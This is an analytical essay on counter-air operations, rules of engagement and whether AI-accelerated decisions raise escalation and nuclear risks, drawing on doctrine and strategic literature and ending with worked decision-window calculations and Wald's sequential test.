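# Speed and deliberation in counter-air operations: escalation risk and strategic stability when AI shortens decisions

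## What counter-air operations are and who decides in them

Counter-air operations are the attacks and defences a military uses to try to gain control of the air. They range from bombing an enemy airfield to shooting down one drone over a friendly base, and armies and navies carry them out as well as air forces. Many of the decisions must be made within minutes or seconds, and militaries now use AI to make some of them faster. Strategists disagree about whether this speed makes wars more likely to start or to escalate, even to the use of nuclear weapons.

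In an ordinary case, an operator at an air-defence console sees a new track closing on the air base that the unit defends. The system sends an electronic challenge and gets no friendly reply. The object could be an enemy bomber or cruise missile, a friendly jet with a dead transponder, or an airliner off its route. The operator can fire, wait for more data on the track, or ask a superior. All of this must happen within the decision window, the time between detecting an object and the last moment at which a response can work. Within that window, deliberation means checking the data, considering other explanations, consulting superiors and weighing the political effects of a shot, as distinct from operating the equipment.

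### Offensive and defensive tasks

NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Air and Space Operations* (2026) divides counter-air operations into offensive and defensive ones. Offensive counter-air targets enemy aircraft, missiles and air defences as close to their source as possible, mostly over enemy territory. It has four tasks. Attack operations hit airfields, launchers, fuel stores and their command posts. Suppression of enemy air defences destroys, jams or disrupts ground-based radars and missile batteries so that aircraft can operate. Fighter escorts protect other aircraft on their way to a target and back. Fighter sweeps search an area for enemy aircraft and destroy them.

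Defensive counter-air protects friendly forces and territory from aircraft and missiles. Active defence means detecting, identifying and intercepting the attacker with fighters, surface-to-air missiles, guns or jamming. Passive defence protects without weapons, through early warning, camouflage, hardened shelters, dispersal and quick repair. It deserves more attention in arguments about speed than it gets, because a base that can survive a hit can wait longer before it shoots.

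The usual aim of counter-air operations is air superiority, meaning that one side can operate at a given time and place without prohibitive interference from the other. Forces other than aircraft can also help achieve it. The U.S. Air Force recounts in *Counterair Operations* (2019) that during the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, Egyptian missile batteries in the Sinai kept Israeli aircraft from carrying out their missions until Israeli infantry attacked the batteries.

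American planners prefer offensive counter-air operations to defensive ones. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, in *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017), advise striking aircraft and missiles before they launch or disperse, because an enemy can usually field more missiles than a defender can stop. Target lists may include targets that forces must hit at the onset of hostilities "or even prior to the onset". This approach is tactically sound, but it also encourages forces to strike early, which is why it raises concerns about crises.

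### A defensive engagement, step by step

The operator's problem at the air base passes through seven steps, and at each of them more thought would buy something and cost something.

An air defense engagement begins when radars and other sensors on land, at sea, in the air or in space detect an object. Where commanders have placed those sensors largely determines how much time is left for later decisions. Deliberation at this stage means checking whether a second sensor has detected the same object. If the object is still out of that sensor's range, the check has to wait until it flies into range.

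A machine process or a human operator has to evaluate radar returns, or echoes, before they become a track, the digital record of one object that units share over a network. Watching an aircraft for longer gives a steadier reading of its course, speed and height, and may show why it has left a civilian route, but the aircraft gets closer in the meantime.

The next step is combat identification, which means deciding whether the object is hostile, friendly or neutral with enough confidence to act. Positive identification rests on physical evidence, such as a coded reply from a transponder, the object's electronic emissions or a pilot's sighting. Procedural identification rests on behaviour. An aircraft that keeps to the agreed corridor and height counts as friendly, and one that breaks the rules may count as hostile if nobody can identify it otherwise. Another practice is to extend one aircraft's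 identity to others flying near it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe this as "guilt by association" and warn that it can lead to mistakes. The U.S. Air Force distinguishes three levels of identification, which establish the object's allegiance, type and intent. Intent matters most for escalation, but sensors are least able to determine it.

Extra time is most useful for identifying an aircraft, because a fighter needs several minutes to get close enough to look. Some warships and the Patriot missile system can instead identify objects automatically, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff say reduces the crew's workload and produces faster results in crowded airspace. They also list the risks of friendly fire, attacks on civilians, and hostile aircraft being mistaken for friendly ones. Human oversight helps only if people actually check the machine's output. Automation bias is the tendency to accept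 that output without checking it, and Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, traces it to overconfidence. Users who expect a new technology to solve everything stop looking for its errors.

The identification required before firing also depends on the threat. The Joint Chiefs of Staff accept that when many aircraft and cruise missiles attack at once, possibly carrying weapons of mass destruction, a commander may have to act on weaker identification to keep any from getting through. Checks are therefore weakest when the air picture is most confusing, and a mistaken shot during such a raid may be easier to excuse than one in a quiet crisis.

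The fourth step is to assign a weapon. US forces separate the authority to commit from the authority to fire. Authority to commit lets a unit send a fighter to intercept the track or aim a missile battery at it. This gives the operator an option between shooting and doing nothing, and superiors can talk while the battery gets ready. However, the other aircraft's crew may detect the battery's fire-control radar and take it for the start of an attack. A fighter pilot can look at the target and turn away, but a fighter needs more lead time than a missile battery.

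The next step is to seek authorisation from a superior, which brings in people who may know that a friendly flight is due or that diplomats are negotiating. This takes the length of the call, plus the time the superior needs to understand a picture that the operator has already been watching. The Joint Chiefs of Staff tell units to take every opportunity "within tactical timelines" to clear up doubts before firing. Doctrine like this records what commanders want, but finding out how crews behave when a track is heading towards them requires incident records and experiments.

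The unit fires once it receives the order. Against ballistic missiles, US planners like to leave time for shoot-look-shoot, in which the unit fires, checks the result and fires again only if necessary. This saves interceptors and allows a moment of judgement between shots. It also requires an early first shot, which leaves less time to decide whether to take it.

The last step is to assess whether the shot worked and whether the target was what the crew thought it was. Doing this carefully takes attention from the next track, but it also gives commanders a chance to discover a mistake before the other side draws its own conclusions.

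### Striking a mobile launcher

An offensive strike follows much the same steps, but the enemy determines how much time there is. A truck carrying a missile comes out of hiding, fires or prepares to fire, and drives off. The Joint Chiefs of Staff note that such a target is often open to attack for only minutes.

Satellites, aircraft or intercepted signals locate the launcher, often from the flash of a launch. Analysts then have to tell it from a decoy and check that no friendly special forces are nearby. A second look from another angle would help, but the launcher may have moved by then. To save time, planners keep armed aircraft circling, give them a fixed target to bomb if no launcher is found, and delegate the authority to strike in advance. Assessing the strike is harder than in air defence, because the wreck lies in enemy territory and may be that of a plywood decoy.

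The decision is harder still when a launcher can deliver weapons of mass destruction. The U.S. Air Force would normally divert aircraft from a less urgent target, such as a surface-to-air missile site, to attack it. But the Joint Chiefs of Staff point out that escalation concerns may put some of an enemy's weapons of mass destruction, and their delivery systems, on a restricted or no-strike list. Both positions are reasonable, and the same launcher can fall under both. Deciding which applies is a political judgement that a pilot with a few minutes can't make alone, so someone has to make it beforehand.

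### Rules of engagement and the authority to fire

Rules of engagement record that earlier judgement as orders setting out when, and within what limits, forces may start or continue fighting. In counter-air operations, they might forbid firing at a target beyond visual range or across an international border. They also have to cover civilian air corridors, which airliners, even an adversary's, may keep using until the proper authority closes them.

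US rules treat self-defence separately. A unit commander always has the right and the duty to respond to a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent, but should try to calm the situation first "if time and circumstances permit". When there is less time to decide, this expectation of restraint is less likely to apply, while the right to shoot remains.

Writing rules in advance lets people deliberate before an event rather than during it. This works well when the event resembles what the drafters had in mind. In an alliance, drafting is slow because governments attach conditions to the use of their forces and NATO lets a national representative veto particular missions. The Joint Chiefs of Staff want agreements on missile defence in place beforehand, because nobody will have time to consult governments during an attack.

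Engagement authority is the right to order fire on a target. In a US-led campaign it starts with the joint force commander, who runs the whole operation, and normally passes to the area air defence commander, who may delegate it to regional and sector commanders or to single fire units. How far down it goes depends on the target. In the 2017 text, short-range units at the lowest level may engage cruise missiles and drones on their own authority, and missile batteries may engage ballistic missiles. The decision to engage aircraft, which usually carry people, normally stays with the sector commander or higher. Authority to use the interceptors that defend the American homeland against ballistic missiles originates with the president.

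Because the type of target determines who decides, misidentifying a target can also give the decision to the wrong person. If the crew mistakes an aircraft for a cruise missile, the sector commander who should have had a say may not hear about it until afterwards.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff also say that, as a conflict progresses, a commander may let lower levels prepare engagements but reserve the authority to fire for higher command "to prevent inadvertent escalation by a lower-level command". American doctrine writers therefore already treat slow, high-level authorisation as a safeguard against escalation that commanders can use when they think the political situation calls for it.

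### Central control and local execution

Who runs an air campaign is a separate question from who may fire a given shot, though the same vocabulary is used for both. Western air forces have long organised campaigns by centralised control and decentralised execution. One air commander sets priorities and allocates the aircraft, and the units decide how to fly the missions. NATO still prefers this method and gives practical reasons for it. Aircraft are scarce and in demand, and without a single commander they would be split into small groups and sent on unimportant missions. Execution is decentralised because no one person can follow everything in a large air campaign, and because local decisions are quicker and can still be made when communications are lost.

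The U.S. Air Force takes an even firmer position in its 2019 text, which calls centralised execution, with senior officers directing missions from outside the cockpit, "seldom, if ever, appropriate" for counter-air operations, especially offensive ones, because crews lose flexibility and situational awareness. It adds that strict rules can teach airmen to wait for approval when they should act. A new edition, *Counterair Operations*, came out in June 2023. The Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair Operations* lists a new format, wording aligned with a joint publication that the Joint Chiefs had renewed in April 2023, and added material on space and on the source of rules of engagement. It lists no change on execution.

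The larger shift came in 2021, when the U.S. Air Force adopted centralised command, distributed control and decentralised execution in its general doctrine. Mulgund, in *Evolving the Command and Control of Airpower*, describes this as an evolution of the old tenet. It is meant to let subordinate commanders plan and run operations themselves if an enemy cuts them off from headquarters. The change is partial so far. In *Command and Control* (2025), the Air Force still prefers centralised control through the theatre's air operations centre and distributes control only when conditions require it.

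A pilot who is free to choose the route, height and tactics can still need permission to fire. Confusingly, air-defence units use "centralised control" to mean that a higher headquarters must approve each target before they fire. US forces normally use this mode against aircraft. Under decentralised control, the headquarters watches and steps in only in exceptional cases. A unit that has lost all contact operates autonomously, and its commander takes full responsibility under the rules and orders already received.

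Attackers try to cut air-defence units off from central command. In 1991 coalition planners targeted the centre of Iraq's air-defence network because they thought its crews could not work effectively without central direction. The U.S. Air Force observes that a missile site forced to operate alone is often less dangerous to aircraft. Such a site may be more dangerous politically, however, because if the opponent's rules resemble the American ones, a successful strike on its command posts leaves engagement authority with isolated crews who know the least about the wider situation.

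### Stability and unintended escalation

Strategic stability is a condition in which rivals, even in a crisis, feel no pressure to strike first or to escalate. Horowitz stresses that stable rivals can still go to war, but only because at least one of them has chosen to. The term comes from nuclear strategy, where stability depends heavily on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. A government sure of that ability can wait out an ambiguous warning. Horowitz argues that such a government is also less likely to build AI into its nuclear forces in dangerous ways, though he grants that evidence on this is still scarce.

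Counter-air operations can produce both forms of unintended escalation, accidental and inadvertent. Accidental escalation follows from an act nobody intended, such as a malfunction or a mistaken shot. For example, a crew might shoot down an airliner that it believes is a bomber. Inadvertent escalation follows from a deliberate act that one side did not expect the other to find escalatory. Enemy leaders might conclude that a nuclear strike is coming, for instance, after a crew destroys a radar it was ordered to attack.

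They could draw that conclusion because of entanglement, the mixing of nuclear and conventional forces, sensors or command systems so that an attack on one threatens the other. Offensive counter-air creates many opportunities for this because its ordinary target lists include early-warning radars, command centres, mobile missile launchers and the systems that support satellites. The Joint Chiefs of Staff even count submarines armed with ballistic missiles as possible targets, subject to the rules of engagement and the commander's wishes about escalation.

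The two forms call for different kinds of deliberation. More time at the console might save the airliner, because the fault lay in the data or in how the crew read it. More time there would not save the radar, because the crew's information was correct. Someone who knew what else the radar was used for would have had to review the target list, probably days earlier.

### Three things called speed

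People who argue about speed in air warfare often mean different things by it. A fast weapon reaches its target sooner, which gives the defender less time to decide. Fast information processing completes detection, tracking and identification sooner, which leaves more of that time for judgement. A fast decision to use force means using less of the available time to deliberate, however much time there is and however good the computers are.

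Faster information does not necessarily lead to faster decisions. In the first months of the war in Afghanistan, according to the analyst Benjamin Lambeth, whom the U.S. Air Force quotes, new technology cut the time from sensor to shooter in some cases from hours to minutes. But the approval process then became so crowded that the whole sequence took longer, and some moving targets got away. The Air Force treats this as a warning about meddling headquarters, which is right if the only concern is hitting targets. The Mitchell Institute (2026), an American air-power think tank, wants to deliberately separate information sharing from decision authority, with information shared tightly across the force and authority spread among subordinate commanders. That would keep human judgement in the system, but the people deciding would be close to the fight and not always able to see how a strike will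 look from the other capital.

The U.S. Air Force states in its 2025 doctrine that the purpose of any decision cycle is to make decisions "with advantageous speed", and that commanders who make appropriate decisions faster than their opponents will gain the initiative. It may take longer to find out whether a decision was appropriate than whether it was fast. If software identifies the track over the air base sooner than a human crew could, the commander still decides whether to use the time gained to fire earlier or to call the sector headquarters.

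## The strategic arguments for and against the danger of speed

Faster identification gives a commander extra minutes, and strategists disagree about what happens when militaries use those minutes to act instead of think. There are five separate arguments that this is dangerous. Each relies on a premise that the others do not need, so a good reply to one may not answer the others. Most are older than modern AI, and one would largely hold even if every pilot and console operator had as much time as they wanted.

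### A hurried shot that looks deliberate

The simplest argument starts at the air-defence console.

1. A crew with little time misidentifies an aircraft and shoots it down.
2. The government whose people were on board learns that they are dead before it learns why.
3. It concludes that the other side meant to kill them and may be about to attack again.
4. It retaliates. The other government, which knows that its crew made a mistake, regards the retaliation as an attack and answers it.

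The argument depends on the other government believing that the shot was deliberate. A government that accepts that it was a mistake may still demand an apology or compensation, but it has no reason to expect another missile.

A paper on The Forge, an Australian defence website, argues that automated weapons make this misreading more likely, because outsiders can't easily tell a malfunction from an order. Its main example is Iran Air Flight 655, which the American warship USS Vincennes shot down over the Persian Gulf in 1988, killing all 290 passengers. Washington insisted that it was an accident. Iranian leaders called it deliberate, and Ayatollah Khomeini urged his people to go to the front and fight America. The case is good evidence that governments misread mistaken shots, but weaker evidence of escalation, since the paper lists speeches and decades of bitterness as consequences and no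 military reprisal.

*A Stable Nuclear Future* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) reports that accidents have often raised tensions between countries but have not led to escalation, and that there is no known case of an accidental war. This record should lower estimates of the danger, but it does not settle whether accidents would lead to escalation in faster wars, because a government that has days to hear an explanation can more easily accept it than one that expects the next missile within minutes.

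Time can also allow leaders to call off retaliation. In 2019 Iran shot down an American Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, near the Strait of Hormuz. President Trump ordered a strike but cancelled it less than an hour before it was due because he was concerned about escalation and proportionality. The United States instead used cyberattacks against Iranian radars and missile batteries. The episode shows a leader using a late pause to choose a milder response, but it is not evidence of what happens after a mistake, because Iran had fired on purpose.

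It also mattered that no one had died. The paper on The Forge reports war games by the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg in which players retaliated less aggressively after losing a drone than after losing a crewed aircraft. Replacing crewed aircraft with drones might therefore make mistaken shots less dangerous. But the paper argues that it also makes shots more frequent, because commanders take bigger risks when they expect the other side to tolerate the loss. Iran probably took that risk in 2019 and came within an hour of retaliation. Both effects seem real, and nobody has measured which is larger.

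Better software could also prevent the mistake. Horowitz points out that tired, angry or undertrained people make lethal errors, and that algorithms might make fewer. Critics of automation reply that the number of errors matters less than how serious they are and how many go unnoticed, because people are poor at supervising machines that are nearly always right. Their point about supervision is fair, but a system that errs less often also leaves fewer errors to miss.

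A harder problem is signaling, after the shot, that it was an accident. Horowitz observes that this is difficult when software was involved, which is one reason he wants states to agree in advance on how to handle such incidents. A government can put a captain before an inquiry and publish the findings, but it will be much less willing to show a rival its targeting code.

### Blinding the defences around nuclear forces

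In the last decade of the Cold War, the American political scientist Barry Posen argued that a war could escalate without operator error. *Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Posen, 1982) warned that a major conventional war would press leaders into decisions they neither intended nor wished to make. *Inadvertent Escalation* (Posen, 1992) described nuclear escalation as a possible "natural accompaniment" of ordinary fighting on land, at sea or in the air, requiring neither an accident nor a preference for nuclear war. The book devotes a chapter to the air war and models the suppression of enemy air defences in an appendix.

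Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the West Would Have Won* describes both sides' plans for a war in Europe between NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance. NATO's air forces wanted control of the air first, so that reinforcements could fly in and fighters could attack Soviet armour. Commanders could meanwhile hold part of the fleet in reserve for nuclear strikes. The Warsaw Pact's air armies planned to deny NATO that control by attacking its airfields and radar sites.

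1. NATO aircraft destroy radars and missile batteries to clear a way to conventional targets.
2. The same attacks leave gaps in Soviet warning and open a route to airfields, launchers and command posts on which nuclear forces depend.
3. Soviet commanders can't tell whether the aircraft coming through carry conventional or nuclear bombs, and they know that NATO has both.
4. Fearing the loss of their nuclear weapons, they disperse them, loosen control over them or use them.

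The argument that speed is dangerous assumes that damage to a country's air defences also weakens its nuclear deterrent, or that its leaders will at least believe it does. A campaign that destroys the country's radars in one night leaves the attacker no time to explain that its aims are limited, and the defender no time to notice that its missiles are still intact. However, a slower campaign would destroy the same radars unless planners had taken them off the target list.

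Johnson (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence*, extends the argument to drone swarms, large groups of drones that coordinate with one another. Although a single cheap drone is no threat to a modern stealth fighter, hundreds might evade or overwhelm even heavy air defences, such as those on China's coast. Some could carry jammers or cyberweapons to blind sensors ahead of long-range bombers. If the defender is the weaker nuclear power, it could face what Johnson calls a "use-them-or-lose-them" situation.

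Very fast gliding missiles would add to the uncertainty because they can change course in flight. If Chinese sensors detected one leaving the United States, Beijing might not know whether it was headed for China. Even after learning that it was, Beijing would still be unsure of the exact target and the type of warhead. Johnson expects leaders facing such doubts to assume the worst.

Some military systems already in service have both nuclear and conventional roles. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) gives examples in *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025). American early-warning satellites detect both nuclear and non-nuclear attacks. American stealth bombers that can carry nuclear weapons also fly conventional missions against ships. Russia's Iskander launcher fires short-range missiles with either nuclear or conventional warheads,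 so a pilot who destroys one in a routine offensive counter-air mission may also be destroying part of Russia's nuclear arsenal.

Sceptics answer that it is much easier to frighten a nuclear power than to disarm it. The scholars Keir Lieber and Daryl Press had argued that better sensors and accuracy were making nuclear arsenals vulnerable. They said satellites passing over roads every 24 minutes, together with drones and other aircraft, could track mobile missile launchers. Horowitz and colleagues think this assumes a surprise attack on an unprepared enemy. In a war already under way, the defender would hide its launchers, set out decoys and attack the sensors. The attacker would have to find, follow and hit every launcher before it moved, and any weapon it missed could destroy a city.

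Submarines make it even harder to disarm a nuclear power. Undersea drones run on batteries, detect submarines only at short range and struggle to send data through water. Horowitz and colleagues find that Britain and China are the only nuclear powers whose missile submarines must pass through narrow waters to threaten their main targets, and China also has mobile land-based missiles that can reach the whole United States. A government with missile submarines safely at sea can still retaliate after losing its air defences.

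Johnson accepts that experts disagree about the technology and that some doubt swarms will be able to hunt submarines reliably within a decade. But he holds that if leaders believe their forces are vulnerable, that is enough to destabilise, whether or not the threat is real. This makes his argument hard to refute, because no finding about batteries or sensors can count against it. Evidence of what leaders believe could, but Johnson concedes that testing his Chinese example would require a better understanding of how China thinks about its nuclear and non-nuclear forces.

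An older disagreement is about whether limited war between nuclear powers is possible at all. *Threading the Needle* (2025), a study of conventional coercion in nuclear crises, describes two camps. One holds that a nuclear power can use conventional force for limited aims because its nuclear weapons deter the loser from escalating. The other holds that escalation is hard to control and that nuclear war could happen despite everyone's efforts to avoid it. The study's test case is India's use of conventional pressure on Pakistan in the Kargil War and the 2001–2002 standoff.

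If the first camp is right, a state that is losing its radars has good reason to tolerate the loss, but only if it believes the attack will stay limited. Attacks on the sensors that watch for nuclear strikes are the most likely to destroy that belief. Real attacks near nuclear forces are better evidence on this than either theory.

### Attacking first out of fear

Suppose two rivals each keep most of their fighters on a few open airfields, so whichever attacks first would catch the other's aircraft on the ground. The economist Thomas Schelling, a founder of nuclear strategy, saw that this advantage can cause a war even when both governments would prefer peace.

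1. Each government would rather have peace than war, but would rather strike first than be struck.
2. Each knows that the other is in the same position.
3. Each therefore sees that the other might attack out of fear alone, and that its own fear gives the other more to be afraid of.
4. Precautions such as arming aircraft or moving missile batteries forward look like preparations for an attack.
5. One side strikes, sincerely believing that it is defending itself.

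Strategists call this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. A formula can express it by comparing the harm from waiting with the harm from striking first. It can develop without an aggressor, and every step after the first can be rational.

The argument that speed is dangerous assumes that moving first brings a large advantage. Horowitz and colleagues quote Schelling's definition of a stable nuclear balance as one in which neither side, by striking first, can destroy the other's ability to strike back. They also cite his phrase "premium on haste" for the advantage that some weapons give to whoever acts sooner. Similarly, if passive defence protects aircraft on their airfields, each side risks little by waiting, and mutual fear of attack gives neither a reason to strike first. Short warning increases the pressure to act, since a government with only minutes can't check whether the armed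 aircraft across the border are there for an exercise.

AI could increase or reduce the advantage of attacking first. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, Altmann and Sauer (2017), who favour a ban on autonomous weapons, expect these weapons to increase it. Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without further human action. They put no crews at risk, can be cheap enough to throw away, and can attack from many directions at once in swarms. Altmann and Sauer think that none of these features is decisive alone, but that together they give a strong incentive to attack first. Johnson points out that swarms might also help the defence by forming a wall of drones that absorbs or decoys incoming missiles. If that worked, a first strike would achieve less.

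Better surveillance may also reduce the fear of surprise attack. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that software able to make sense of a crowded air picture could show leaders that no such attack is coming. A government that knows its rival has this software would also have less to gain from attempting one. But leaders need to know what an approaching weapon is for as well as where it is, so extra minutes of warning are much more useful when sensors can help establish both. Early detection might make Beijing more confident that its forces would survive, but Johnson warns that it could equally give Chinese leaders longer to worry about a missile whose target and warhead remain unknown.

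Preemptive wars have been rare, which gives some reassurance. Horowitz and colleagues cite a 1995 article by the political scientist Dan Reiter subtitled "Preemptive Wars Almost Never Happen". Governments apparently find it very hard to start a war to avoid one that might never come. This rarity is a good reason to doubt that any particular crisis will end in preemption. It is less reassuring when the war could be nuclear, and the historical cases come mostly from periods when an attack took longer to arrive.

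SIPRI notes that missiles fired between India and Pakistan travel only a short distance, which increases the pressure to respond quickly. But the same closeness may make each government reluctant to use nuclear weapons, because the fallout could drift back over its own territory.

### Machines reacting to machines

In the arguments so far, people still decide whether to fight. Altmann and Sauer describe how people might lose control of that decision.

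1. In a political crisis, two rivals deploy autonomous swarms close to each other.
2. Each lets its software evade or counter-attack within a split second, since a swarm that waits for human approval may not survive.
3. One swarm's software mistakes a false sign for an attack. It might classify glinting sunlight as a rocket flame, or an odd manoeuvre as an approach.
4. It responds, and the other swarm's software responds to the response.
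5. The two swarms are fighting before anyone on either side has understood the first signal.

According to Altmann and Sauer, this could happen only if both sides had weapons authorized to fire without human approval. When both do, testing offers little protection, because neither military can rehearse against the other's real software before a crisis.

Runaway interactions between programs happen in civilian life. In April 2011 the pricing programs of two Amazon booksellers kept reacting to each other until an out-of-print biology textbook was listed at $23.7 million. One seller eventually noticed, and nobody had bought the book. On 6 May 2010 automated high-speed trading played an essential part in the "flash crash", a sudden collapse of American share prices. Circuit breakers, rules that suspend trading when prices move too sharply, stopped it from spreading further.

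Altmann and Sauer acknowledge an important limit to the stock-market comparison. States have no authority above them that can make everyone stop, as traders in a market do. Rival swarms would therefore have no circuit breaker unless governments had agreed on one beforehand, which makes war more dangerous than trading in this respect.

In other respects the comparison probably exaggerates. Drones run out of fuel and weapons, while trading programs can exchange orders all day. A clash between two swarms is also smaller than a war, and leaders would still have to decide whether to treat it as the start of one. As after any mistaken shot, they would have to judge whether the other side meant it. The danger is greatest if the swarms have hit something whose loss would force leaders to respond before they knew, such as a command post or an early-warning radar.

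Altmann and Sauer contrast this with the false alarms of the Cold War, when sunlight reflected off clouds or a training tape loaded by accident looked like a nuclear missile attack. People checked and held back each time, which they could do because bombers and cruise missiles needed hours to arrive and ballistic missiles 10 to 30 minutes. After the Cuban Missile Crisis, they also had a hotline between Washington and Moscow. A swarm that reacts in a fraction of a second leaves people no time to check, hold back or use a hotline.

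Militaries have their own reasons to avoid such a situation. A malfunctioning weapon that fires faster than its operators can intervene may destroy friendly forces, and Altmann and Sauer accept that this gives commanders an incentive to keep people in the decision chain. Horowitz argues more broadly that militaries want their systems to work, and that a weapon with a large safety flaw does not work well. In the American forces, fear that AI can't be fully tested is already a major obstacle to its adoption.

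Competition encourages states to delegate more decisions to machines. In 2016 Robert Work, then the US deputy defence secretary, said that the United States would not let machines make lethal decisions, except perhaps where events move faster than people can react, as in cyber or electronic warfare. He added that the country might have to reconsider if a rival were more willing to delegate.

Parts of air warfare already fall within that exception. Some defensive weapons can fire on incoming missiles or mortar shells without a human decision, because there is no time for one. Johnson also describes loitering munitions, drones that circle until they detect an enemy air-defence radar and then dive at it. A clash between these two kinds of weapon is a smaller and more believable version of the scenario than a duel between swarms. However, the defensive systems work within narrow limits and mostly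 against uncrewed targets, and neither they nor the drones can widen the war on their own.

### Losing too fast to think

Horowitz and colleagues argued in 2019 that speed on a conventional battlefield may also change how governments handle their nuclear weapons, and Horowitz returned to this argument in 2026.

1. AI helps one side to find targets, suppress air defences and plan new strikes faster than its opponent can respond.
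2. The opponent, which has nuclear weapons, fears that it could lose the war, or its leadership, before anyone has made a reasoned decision about using them.
3. It adopts a riskier posture in advance. It may choose launch on warning, which means firing when sensors report an attack and before the warheads land. Or it may pre-delegate, giving commanders in the field authority to use nuclear weapons if they lose contact with the capital.
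4. A false alarm or a local misjudgement is then enough to start a nuclear war.

The fear of defeat matters more than the defeat itself, because a government that expects future wars to be fast may change its posture, and the new posture remains dangerous even in a crisis with little fighting. Horowitz also draws on Daniel Kahneman's distinction between quick, intuitive judgement and slower, effortful reasoning. People under time pressure rely more on intuition, which is a poor way to assess an ambiguous warning.

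The Cold War provides a precedent for the change in posture. Blair (1993) concluded in *The logic of accidental nuclear war* that American and Soviet command systems became highly vulnerable to attack, came to depend on launch on warning and on early-warning equipment of doubtful reliability, and were prone to delegate the authority to launch. Both governments mainly feared losing their command systems in a nuclear attack. It is uncertain whether the prospect of a quick conventional defeat would push a government as far.

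Horowitz doubts the argument's assumption that frightened leaders will give up control. Leaders usually try to preserve their freedom of action in a conflict, and militaries insist on tight control over their most destructive weapons. Nuclear war plans also already allow for conventional defeat, since most situations in which a state would use nuclear weapons begin with setbacks on the conventional battlefield. Losing faster would make those situations more stressful, but it would not create new ones. He acknowledges that conventional and nuclear forces sometimes share command systems, which complicates his case. An offensive counter-air campaign that destroys the shared links could cause the loss of control that leaders fear, even if its planners had no interest in nuclear targets.

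Official promises cover only part of the danger. According to SIPRI, just over half of the nine nuclear-armed states have explicitly said that they will keep decisions about nuclear use under human control. That promise rules out leaving the decision to a machine, but it would not stop a government from launching on warning if a person gave the order, or from delegating authority to a human commander in a bunker or a submarine.

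Horowitz also argues that AI can give leaders more time before impact by recognising a missile launch sooner. They can use that time to question a false warning or consider alternatives to immediate retaliation. SIPRI warns, however, that decision-support systems, software that recommends courses of action, can bias users towards acting when they can't see the reasons for the advice. Horowitz and colleagues also suggest that faster reactions could give one side more time if only that side had them, but leave both sides worse off if both did.

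A country facing quick defeat could also choose to launch a nuclear strike, without any false alarm. Horowitz and colleagues report that Russia and Pakistan have indicated that they might use nuclear weapons in a limited way to end a conventional war they were losing. If AI gives the stronger side a decisive advantage in the air, the weaker side has more reason to rely on such threats. But much of the technology comes from commercial firms and spreads quickly, so it might instead help weaker states catch up and defend their own airspace, which would reduce their need to threaten nuclear war over it.

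### Second-strike confidence and the lack of evidence

Horowitz thinks how much of this happens depends most on how confident governments are in their second-strike forces. He expects states that see their arsenals as vulnerable, such as North Korea and perhaps Pakistan, to be more tempted by automation than the United States. He sees Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear submarines and bombers as consistent with this. Autocrats may also be tempted because machines would reduce their dependence on soldiers who might disobey.

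This account is plausible, but it is less reassuring in counter-air operations than elsewhere. Attacks on radars, airfields and mobile launchers can weaken the confidence that is supposed to keep a government cautious. The account is therefore most reassuring for states with many submarines at sea, which already had the least to fear.

Trust in the technology also changes over time. Horowitz expects the overconfidence behind automation bias to come early in a system's life. Disappointment then produces a "trust gap", in which users underuse a system that has improved, until experience brings their expectations into line with its performance. An overconfident officer may believe a false alarm, and a distrustful one may ignore the software that would have exposed it. The risk may be highest soon after a system enters service, and it need not rise steadily as militaries adopt more AI.

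Horowitz does not conclude whether AI makes nuclear war more likely overall, because there are logical arguments on both sides and the use of AI in nuclear forces is too recent to support even a weak empirical claim. SIPRI also leaves open whether AI outside nuclear systems creates new risks, worsens existing ones or changes the nature of nuclear escalation. The evidence on conventional air operations is better, because crews have been making hurried decisions about unidentified aircraft for decades and investigators have been able to study some that ended in disaster.

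That older record is relevant because little in the five arguments depends on whether a weapon uses AI. In Johnson's view, AI amplifies trends that would have occurred without it, including faster warfare, shorter decision times and the mixing of nuclear with conventional forces. An opponent has to deal with a weapon's effects, such as how much warning it gives or which radar it destroys. A fast missile with simple guidance can leave an air-defence crew as little time to decide as one steered by a neural network.

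## Calculating what extra seconds are worth

The time an air-defence crew has to respond to a fast missile depends on the missile's speed, how far away the crew detects it, and how close it can get before an interceptor can no longer stop it. The speeds, distances, error rates and costs in the worked examples are illustrative and describe no real weapon. Figures from real warning systems appear with their sources.

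### The decision window

Suppose a crew detects a missile at 30 km and must engage it before it comes within 5 km. The missile covers those 25 km in 100 seconds at 250 m/s, roughly the speed of an ordinary cruise missile, and in 25 seconds at 1,000 m/s, about three times the speed of sound. A radar with 10 km more range would add 40 seconds against the slower missile but only 10 against the faster one.

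People can use only part of that time to think. Allgood, Schryver and Miller simulated how aircraft identify targets on the ground, and divided the delay into transponder lag, transmission, message extraction, display and human decision.

Rice (2022) models the probability that finding, fixing, tracking, targeting and engaging an object will all fit within the window. If each of the five steps takes 5 seconds on average, with times that vary exponentially, so that most are short and a few are long, the average total is 25 seconds. That equals the window against the fast missile, but the crew finishes in time only 56% of the time. Cutting each step to 4 seconds raises that to 75%. Against the slow missile, the crew would be late fewer than twice in 100,000 attempts even at 5 seconds per step, so the same cut barely improves its chance of completing the engagement, and the crew could use the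 saved time for checking instead.

This arithmetic assumes one missile flying straight at a constant speed. A real one may fly low and appear late, and in a raid the crew must divide its attention among multiple tracks.

### Wald's sequential test

An operator who is unsure about a track has to decide whether to look again. *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) gives a rule for when to stop looking.

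1. After each look, the operator's software works out how probable the reading would be if the aircraft were hostile, and how probable if it were friendly, and divides the first by the second.
2. It adds the natural logarithm of that ratio to a running total. A positive number points towards hostile and a negative one towards friendly.
3. If the total reaches an upper threshold, the verdict is "hostile". If it reaches a lower threshold, the verdict is "friendly".
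4. If the total is still between the two, the software takes another look.

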